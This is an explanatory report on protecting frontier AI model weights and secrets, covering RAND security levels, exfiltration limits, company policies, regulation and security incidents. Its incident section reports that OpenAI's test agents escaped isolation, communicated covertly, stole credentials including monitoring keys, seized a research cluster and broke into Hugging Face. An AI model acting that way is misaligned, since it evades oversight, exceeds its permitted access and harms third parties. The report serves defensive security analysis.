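Keeping fewer copies of the weights makes theft harder, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded one. RAND gave both classes of state attacker a better than 80 per cent chance of making progress by finding an extra, less secure copy. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off employees' own machines. At SL3, they are kept in a few centrally managed places, and making a full copy requires approval from several people, including an executive, so researchers can no longer put a model wherever it is convenient to experiment. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker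 said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

RAND's SL3 guidelines limit how many people can access the weights. They allow 100 people to run their own code on the weights with a limit on what comes out, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or infeasible. Much of the burden falls on research, because popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings give the user full access to the weights. RAND proposes building interfaces that let people use the weights without reading them, such as one that accepts text and returns only text.

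**Limits on outgoing data.** Even a thief who has got past every other defence still has to get a large file out. The time this takes is

time = size of the file ÷ rate at which data can leave

A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. RAND advises defenders to assume 4 bits even if they store the weights at higher precision, because a thief can discard the extra bits and still have a good model. At 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for office networks, copying the file takes about three hours.

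RAND gives examples of much lower limits for the top three levels. At SL3, a server that lets researchers run any code they like might release 400 kilobytes an hour. At SL4, hardware might limit the total data leaving through all connections to 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, which is 70 gigabytes for this model. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network in any form. The table applies these fixed limits to three amounts of data.

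| Data the thief needs | 1 gigabit per second | 400 kilobytes an hour (SL3) | 70 gigabytes a year (SL4) | 50 gigabytes a month (SL5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 terabytes | 3 hours | 400 years | 20 years | 28 months |
| 140 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 40 years | 2 years | 12 weeks |
| 14 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 4 years | 10 weeks | 9 days |

The SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit for a model of this size, but SL5 requires several people to review and approve everything that leaves. RAND also suggests a quota for SL3 of 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 researchers. One corrupt researcher would need 117 years to remove the whole model, and all 50 working together would need 28 months.

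The middle row matters because a thief may not need all the weights. RAND suggests that a quarter of them might be enough for dangerous abilities if the model consists of separate experts, and it advises defenders to set limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is. Open-weight models trail closed ones by three to eight months, so a thief who needs 28 months would probably end up with a model worse than the best open-weight model available by then, while one who needs 12 weeks could still steal a better one.

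A company could tighten the limit for a smaller model, but this would soon interfere with ordinary use. Seventy gigabytes a year is about 2.2 kilobytes a second, or about 370 English words. That would be enough for a research team but not for a product with millions of users, unless the company ran many separate installations, each with its own limit. For a 14-gigabyte model, a limit of 5 per cent of its size a year would allow only about four words a second. RAND accepts that limits on outgoing data may stop being practical if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities.

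The experts disagreed sharply about this measure. Some called it extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The arithmetic favours the measure when a few researchers use a very large model, but not when a company serves the public or the model is small.

**Confidential computing** keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, which runs only approved code and releases only the model's answers. An intruder who controls the rest of the machine would find nothing usable. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, but in mid-2024 the technology was immature on AI chips and did not protect against physical attacks.

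This protection still had gaps in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for part of it, and that chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would release. New security features take years to design into a chip, so a laboratory has to ask for them long before it needs them.

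To guard against insiders, a company at SL3 checks the background of every employee and, every six months, screens those with access to the weights. It also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. At SL4, the company's programme is modelled on the one the US government uses for people who handle nuclear weapons. It includes some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. Many researchers used to working at a technology company would find this a drastic change.

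The security team also has more power at SL4, with about 100 members and a veto over product decisions. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights wait at least a day so that several people can object. The company maintains four independent layers of defence, compared with two at SL3 and eight at SL5, and each layer has to hold even if all the others fail.

### Whether anyone can stop a top-priority state operation

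In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Thiergart and colleagues drafted a standard for the SL5 Task Force that is intended to make SL5 achievable. The Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

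In their design, a laboratory does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. This network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and run only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. Nobody can write and run code interactively there, and hardware limits how much data comes out. Shielding stops radio signals from leaving the rooms, staff may not bring in wireless devices, and at least two specially vetted people must be present at all times.

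Each enclave must be in a single facility, with no direct network link to any other enclave. Some companies train one model across several sites when no single site has enough power or chips, and this requirement could make that impossible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could instead carry updates between sites on encrypted storage once a day.

A network with no outside connections cannot serve paying customers either. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. For a company that depends on subscriptions, this kind of SL5 would protect only models it has not launched, though a thief may gain most from those.

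The paper leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attack by a capable state. It also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the laboratory as a kind of insider threat, but this version includes no measures specifically for that threat.

RAND has since become more optimistic about securing facilities that run trained models. According to its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), a company or government could already build such a facility to SL5 with proven technology. The facility would use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and its designers would mathematically verify the most critical components. Because it would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends it for national security,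 emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. RAND proposes detailed design and prototypes as the next steps, so no attacker has yet tested the idea. A developer would also have to protect the weights during training, before they reached such a facility.

Part of the disagreement is about what would count as successful protection. One participant in an online discussion proposed calling security state-proof if a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. A sceptic with a background in formal security replied that nothing could protect a file in use that well. The sceptic also predicted that companies would refuse the necessary isolation and supply-chain controls, then adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent.

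The proposed definition accepts a 10 to 20 per cent chance of losing the weights over two years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 3 to 5 per cent in any six months, and six months is within the range of current estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up. A laboratory that met the definition would therefore usually keep a model to itself until a comparable one was free to download. But the risk may not be constant, because an intruder who spends a year getting in and then goes unnoticed could take each new model as soon as training ends. The percentages are also a suggested target, and nobody has measured whether any laboratory meets it.

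The sceptic's prediction about weak substitutes is a reason for outside checks. In a study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, RAND identified four things that make companies comply: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. RAND's levels for AI laboratories are only a starting point for the security requirements.

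### Why algorithmic secrets are harder to contain

Even if a laboratory guards its weights well, others may still learn how it made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ext"ends RAND's framework to these secrets with the help of 20 experts. It lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to secrets, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of staff in conversation, and getting it from former employees.

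Secrets are small and widely scattered, which is evidence that they are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its secrets are also in documents, messages, code and people's heads. Under RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, a 3-kilobyte description of a training technique would get out in 27 seconds, and a researcher could just remember it. The longer list is not in itself evidence that secrets are harder to protect, since its length depends partly on how finely one divides the methods.

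The experts thought that even amateurs could feasibly exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed credentials, badly configured systems and careless former employees. Unlike the ratings for weights, these ratings are based on yes-or-no answers. Each expert said whether a method was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts judged the method feasible, but it is not an estimate of the chance of success.

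The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the secrets so that few people know all of them. At the lower levels, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the highest level, researchers could work on the most sensitive methods only at approved sites. Their travel would be restricted, and they might live on site. This conflicts with AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its secrets.

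The potential losses are large. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who learns a new method can apply it to several generations of models, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. But the thief also needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use the method. Leaked secrets therefore make a rival state or large company more likely to build its own frontier model, but are much less useful to a criminal or terrorist who cannot train one.

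## What companies and outside assessors report about lab security

No public record shows which of RAND's security levels any laboratory has reached. The evidence comes from the companies' own safety documents and a few outside estimates. Anthropic has published a good deal of detail about its security and acknowledges that its protections aren't designed to stop the most capable thieves.

### Anthropic's account of its own security

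Anthropic guards the weights of its most capable models under a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is its own and differs from RAND's SL3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic aimed to protect these weights against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It put three groups out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company
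- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, which can build new attacks from unknown software flaws
- "sophisticated insiders"

These people would still face the same defences as anyone else, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the defences would stop them.

The third exclusion covers many of the employees best placed to steal the weights, because Anthropic counts an insider as sophisticated if that person has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

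The February report lists ten notable controls. Network limits slow large transfers, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, and only approved software runs on employees' devices. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Requests from outside approved network locations fail even with valid credentials. Most of these measures work best against an outsider who has broken into one account or machine, and two employees acting together could get past the approval rule.

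Anthropic also sells its main models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the security of the weights depends partly on those companies. In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic gave this as one reason it expects the problem to get harder. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists two more: attackers' abilities may grow faster than defences mature, and stealing the weights becomes comparatively attractive as Anthropic makes its models harder to misuse or copy through paid access.

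In August, Anthropic still put sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods out of scope, adding that no frontier developer could currently stop them. That statement is better evidence about Anthropic's own defences than about its rivals', since it presumably has much less information about theirs. The August report also reveals less about the ten controls than Anthropic did in February, when it marked a redaction beside one of them. In August it withheld caveats about six without saying which.

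According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the same report disclosed that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time, and did not intend to release it. The commentator Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that theft of this model would be "extremely bad" and objected that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions.

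### How a requirement became a recommendation

Anthropic used to make stronger security commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) would have required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop states from stealing weights, for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. The company expected to require the same for a model that substantially helped a state's weapons programme. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old policy as a set of required protections backed by a commitment to pause.

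Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only among the industry recommendations. That recommendation covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and models that automate or dramatically speed up research. For the second group, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects and keep thorough records of its AI development.

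Anthropic argues that one careful company can't make the world safe. If it paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This argument has some force for theft, because a thief who fails at one laboratory can try another with a similar model. It is weaker when one company has a clear lead, since no rival's weights would be as valuable.

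The policy partly allows for this. Anthropic says it will delay development if it can't yet make a strong case that the risk from a highly capable model is contained and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model. It also says it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as its competitors' if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

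Anthropic had narrowed its promise about insiders earlier, in May 2025, when it also reported on putting ASL-3 into practice. Before the change, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic reasoned that the main danger from these models was large numbers of people using them without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they made little difference to the risk.

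That reasoning leaves out public leaks. An employee who posts the weights online gives everyone unguarded access, and the company can't fix that afterwards as it could a jailbreak. The risk from a small group also isn't necessarily small. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 employees could take the weights and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one would try is then about 10 per cent. Anthropic's argument depends on the real numbers being low.

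Anthropic sets out its planned improvements in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It postponed a project to test them, originally set for May, until September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. By 19 October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security. It had mostly studied how much the security measures would slow people down, and had not focused on physical protections to match them. It plans to run some trained models in isolated environments soon.

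Anthropic hopes to have made "a strong majority" of the broader improvements on its list by 1 July 2027. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own.

### The other developers

Four other American companies set out their approaches in frameworks published in 2025. The table compares the commitments in those versions.

| Company and document | Main commitment on weight security | Condition or gap |
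|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Security controls for models with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement, and more during development at the "Critical" level | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | RAND levels matched to capabilities, from SL2 for help with weapons to SL4 for automating AI research | The levels are recommendations, and Google DeepMind notes that some measures lose much of their value unless others adopt them |
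| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Restricting high-risk models to a small group and protecting them from hacking and theft | At the highest risk level, protection extends only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information | It makes no equivalent claim about states |

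None of these companies claims that it can already keep out a leading state. Google DeepMind comes closest by recommending SL4, but only for models that can automate AI research. xAI makes the most definite claim about its existing protection, but the word "motivated" applies to both amateurs and well-funded criminal groups.

OpenAI's condition resembles the one Anthropic adopted a year later. Both companies once tied their safeguards to the danger of their own models, and now also consider what their rivals do. This applies marginal-risk reasoning to security, and it has the same weakness as in decisions about release, because each company can cite the others' conduct to justify its own.

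OpenAI's framework is stronger in one respect. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis from about May 2026, describes the framework as an exception among company policies because it accepts that models in the Critical category need extra protection during development, even if OpenAI never releases them. The analysis also notes that OpenAI gives few details of the extra measures, and that some internal models may never undergo the tests that would put them in the category.

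Much less is public about the security of DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers that publish their weights. These companies have less reason to guard a model they are about to release openly. Kimi K3 was closed for only eleven days after its launch, so a thief who took it on launch day would have had it at most eleven days before everyone else. The companies still have reason to protect their models before launch, along with the methods and data they don't publish. If one of them acquired a stolen American model, the company's security would also determine whether anyone else could steal it.

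### What outsiders have estimated

In the FAR.AI talk *Security* on 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly towards SL3. She thought a few advanced ones might have started on parts of SL4, while some were still far below the rest. She said that this was her own estimate and that none of it was publicly stated. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, which brought together about 40 people from across the industry, she was better informed than most outsiders. But her group exists to promote stronger security, and she didn't name the laboratories or explain how she had judged their levels.

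A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the frontier companies broadly at SL3. It cites published policies and reported lapses but describes no inspection of the companies' systems. According to a footnote, Anthropic's practice of allowing only approved software on staff devices is an SL4 measure, but its limits on outgoing data fall short of SL4 because they are enforced in the network, not in hardware. A company can therefore have measures from several levels at once, and its risk of theft may depend most on the weakest one.

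The difference between the two estimates could mean that security improved over the year, but different people made them using different information. "Roughly SL3" overstates Anthropic's protection against insiders, because ASL-3 does not cover many of the insiders SL3 is supposed to stop. The second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, describes protection as uneven across the industry, which fits Thiergart's remark about the stragglers. Its experts reviewed published evidence and did not audit laboratories.

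In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had since fixed. This test is better evidence than an estimate made from documents, but it covered only the monitoring of AI agents and not the rest of the system that protects the weights.

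Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access than outside testers usually have. The public will learn about theft from this only if the evaluators examine weight security and are allowed to publish what they find.

### Why the evidence is thin

Companies have a good reason to keep their defences secret, since a detailed account would help an attacker plan. But secrecy also hides weaknesses from customers and governments, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company is trying to conceal them or to guard against attackers.

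Anthropic (2026) keeps a list of planned security measures from October 2024 on its policy page. The list includes fake model weights to catch intruders, regular sweeps for listening devices, and research tools that work without direct access to the weights. None of these is among the ten controls in the February 2026 report. Anthropic may have put them all in place without saying so, or it may have dropped them. The plans were non-binding, and the report lists only "notable" controls.

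Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used standards. An auditor who applies them checks whether a company has suitable controls and follows them, but this doesn't show whether ten experienced criminals with $1 million could steal the weights.

No common audit fills this gap, and the companies assess their security in different ways. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels, Anthropic lists the attackers it does and doesn't expect to stop, and OpenAI starts from the model's capabilities. An auditor could test them all against RAND's attacker classes and publish only the results, which would reveal little about how the defences work. Companies might still object, because a low score would help thieves choose a target.

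Companies share some information with each other privately. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in June that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum had joined a voluntary agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The forum is an industry-supported body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the agreement leaves out xAI and the Chinese laboratories. Meserole said that work on standards was continuing, and asked for clearer guidance on what competition and export-control law lets companies share and on when information they give the government might become public.

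Companies don't always give members of Congress all the information they request. After a series of incidents involving Anthropic's models, a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The Act doesn't define "adequate" in terms of RAND's security levels or any other scale.

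A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act, is more specific. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including non-state outsiders and insiders, and put suitable measures in place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

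The code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and it ends once the developer publishes the model's weights. The drafters thus accepted part of the argument about marginal risk, that there is little point in guarding a model when people can get a better one free. As open-weight models improve, the exemption will cover more of the older closed models, but it doesn't cover a model more capable than any open-weight one.

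California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. It doesn't require any particular level of protection. Developers must report certain critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer that noticed a foreign intelligence service copying its model might therefore not have to report it under this law.

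The European code and the California law both make companies document more, but that doesn't necessarily make them secure. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the code and, to a lesser extent, on the law. METR warned that it did not believe the template was state of the art.

### Criminals, insiders and states

The evidence is most encouraging about defense against criminals. Anthropic and xAI both say that their security is meant to stop determined non-state thieves, and the two outside estimates put the leading companies at or near the level designed to stop such thieves. An ordinary gang would probably fail to steal the weights from one of the better-protected laboratories, but there is less reason to expect it to fail at the lagging companies that Thiergart mentioned.

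Even the better laboratories can't rely on defences that were adequate a year ago. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed attack using it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Meserole testified that relatively unsophisticated criminals were already making and selling ransomware written by AI.

The evidence supports much less confidence in protection against **insiders**. Anthropic's approval rule should stop many employees from acting alone, but the company explicitly does not promise protection against those with the best access. In August 2026, its monitoring of AI use still didn't cover every employee or all activity on computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wants comprehensive records of its critical development work by January 2027. The other companies' frameworks give outsiders even less information.

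The evidence is clearest about leading states. Anthropic says it can't reliably stop them, and none of the other companies claims it can. Neither outside estimate puts any laboratory fully at SL4, let alone SL5. It is therefore reasonable to plan as if a capable government could steal a frontier model if it tried hard enough, although these documents can't show how often governments try or whether one has already succeeded.

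## Security incidents at AI companies

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of frontier model weights by December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and no company, court or government has done so since. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies did not allege theft of weights, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

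AI companies have had many other security failures, and the table lists the main ones. There is no public evidence that anyone took weights in any of them.

| Incident | What the intruder reached | Who it was | How long it went unnoticed or unstopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Internal messages about its technology | An unidentified hacker | Not public |
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | Over 1,000 files on chips and training systems | An employee, Linwei Ding | Ding still had the files 19 months after starting to copy them |
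| Anthropic, March 2026 | Information about an unreleased model, and the source code of an application | Anyone, because of Anthropic's mistakes | Not public |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of Claude Mythos Preview | An unauthorised group, through a contractor's access | Access began on launch day, but its length is not public |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | 41 servers, passwords and keys, and four private code repositories | OpenAI models under test | Hugging Face noticed within about five days, and OpenAI traced it to its own models after nine |
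| OpenAI, July 2026 | Control of a research cluster and 956 stored secrets | OpenAI models under test | Six days from renewed administrator access to the alert |

### A hacker, an insider and some accidents

*Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that spring, but the public learned of the intrusion only from press reports in July 2024. According to those reports, the hacker read a forum where employees discussed their work but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. What the hacker read may matter less than the fact that a leading laboratory kept an intrusion from the public for more than a year.

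The best-documented insider theft is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. Over about a year from May 2022, Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer; the case did not involve model weights. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that Ding, while still at Google, founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

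A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that espionage requires a link to a foreign state, and that prosecutors had not proved Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on his company, and on a Chinese startup investor and three related entities.

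The evidence in court fits an employee who wanted to start a business, although people often cite the case as an example of Chinese state espionage. In RAND's scheme, Ding belongs with the insiders of OC3. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still succeeded against one of the world's largest technology companies, so a more careful theft probably could too, at least of documents.

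Model weights are much larger than Ding's files and would take far longer to transfer. The evidence at trial included more than 2,000 pages. At 3 kilobytes of plain text each, 2,000 pages would take up 6 megabytes, and a model like Kimi K3 is about 230,000 times larger. Under RAND's SL3 limit on outgoing data, the pages would take 15 hours to transfer, compared with 400 years for the model. Ding's files probably included diagrams, which would make them larger than plain text, but not by anything close to that factor.

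In March 2026, a badly configured content management system made information about Claude Mythos Preview public before Anthropic intended. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming application. These mistakes involved web pages and customer software, which companies routinely release to the public, so one wrong setting can publish private material through an existing channel. A company with closed models has no routine channel for sending weights to the public, so this kind of accident is less likely to release them.

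In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The group apparently used the model as a customer would, so Anthropic could end the access once it found out. But the incident shows that restricting a model to selected users depends on the security of everyone with access, including contractors.

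### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. It ran many copies of each model as agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and intended each agent to work in isolation. OpenAI later found that the agents had exchanged messages through an internal software service and reached the internet.

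The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible when it announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its models had probably carried out the break-in, and it told the public a day later.

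OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the software service. An alert the next day led staff to the test responsible, but those on call decided they did not need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, and OpenAI recognised only then how much control they had. It repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders handling the crash did not understand the importance of the messages.

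The events inside OpenAI on 19 July bear more directly on weight theft. An alert about unusual activity went off at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets (passwords, keys and similar items) from a storage service. Some were credentials for the company's own security monitoring. Agents also took full control of a research cluster. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

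OpenAI says that the incident didn't affect customer data or its products, but it doesn't say whether the incident affected model weights or whether any of the 956 secrets would have given access to the systems that store them. The cluster supported the virtual computers on which agents carried out their tasks, and a company can store weights elsewhere. The agents may therefore have been one step from the weights, or several strong barriers may have remained.

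By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model and closely related models. It found and shut down another version on 29 July. It also moved the weights to restricted storage and removed copies from the places where researchers had kept them. These steps suggest that, once OpenAI looked, it found copies more widely spread than it was comfortable with. They don't imply that anyone had taken the weights, since OpenAI also wanted to stop people from running a model that had misbehaved. RAND's experts thought stray copies were among the weaknesses most useful to a state attacker.

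The outside investigation doesn't settle the question, because the period it covered ended six days before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. They identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

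This was an unusual test of a laboratory's defences against thieves, because the agents began inside the company's systems, with working credentials and a great deal of computing power, which an outside attacker would have to obtain first. But the agents were trying to get a good score on a test, and no account describes them looking for weights, as a thief with the same access would have done. The size of the weights would still have been an obstacle. The agents moved a 731-megabyte private dataset between companies, but a 1.4-terabyte model is about 1,900 times larger.

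OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If so, publishing one company's model could make it easier for criminals to steal another's. Similar accidents have happened elsewhere. In August, Meta reported that one of its models had entered an unnamed company's systems and apparently changed things there (Mehammer, 2026, *Enda en KI-modell hacket utenfor testmiljøet*).

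The investigation at Hugging Face also gave supporters of open weights a good example. The company first tried analysing the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This kept the stolen credentials in-house, and the company worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had reason to publicise this, but the problem was real. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the work despite being about six months behind the American frontier, so the example is a better argument for having some capable open models than for publishing the newest one.

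### Are the weights within reach?

On a pessimistic reading, these incidents include nearly every part of a weight theft except taking the weights. An outsider got in, an employee copied files for a year, the wrong people obtained a contractor's access, and AI agents took over part of a laboratory's research systems. Companies often noticed late or misunderstood what they saw. A capable intelligence service could exploit these weaknesses together, and it would be more careful than Ding and harder to notice than hundreds of agents that crashed the service they were using. Bengio and colleagues also mention an email breach at Microsoft, which has far more security staff than any young AI company.

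However, publicised failures give a distorted picture. Nobody publishes the attempts that the defences stopped, so the share that succeeded is unknown. The intruders also mostly reached messages, documents and customer access, which have to be more widely available than the weights. A company can therefore be careless with its messages and still guard its weights fairly well.

That is the main reason to think the last step is harder. A thief who has got into the company must still find a complete copy of the weights, get permission to read it or defeat the controls, and send out an enormous file without setting off an alarm. Anthropic's limits on large transfers and its rule that a second employee must approve access are aimed at this step. OpenAI's list of improvements after July includes monitoring the volume of data that leaves its research systems, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of this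 monitoring existed before.

But the absence of a known theft could also mean that companies failed to detect one. RAND's experts believed that most serious state operations never become public. OpenAI's own agents broke into another company, and OpenAI learned of it only after the victim announced the attack. Human spies would try to avoid being as conspicuous as those agents were.

A company might also discover a theft and keep quiet. Disclosing it would mean admitting to customers and investors that a rival may have the company's most valuable asset, and California's law would not necessarily require a report. The blogger Linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose its role because Hugging Face had already gone public, but this is a guess about motives. OpenAI announced its role within a day of making the connection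 and later published a long account of its mistakes. The 2023 intrusion is stronger evidence that companies sometimes stay silent, although the intruder read messages, which is much less serious than taking a model.

Perhaps few capable thieves have tried to steal weights, an explanation that people on both sides tend to overlook. Stealing weights in 2023 would have given a state a model that soon became obsolete, and a rival company could get some of the same benefit from distillation or from downloading a free model a few months later. If so, the scarcity of known thefts so far is a poor guide to the future, because models that can find software flaws or speed up AI research are much more attractive targets.

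### How much the silence is worth

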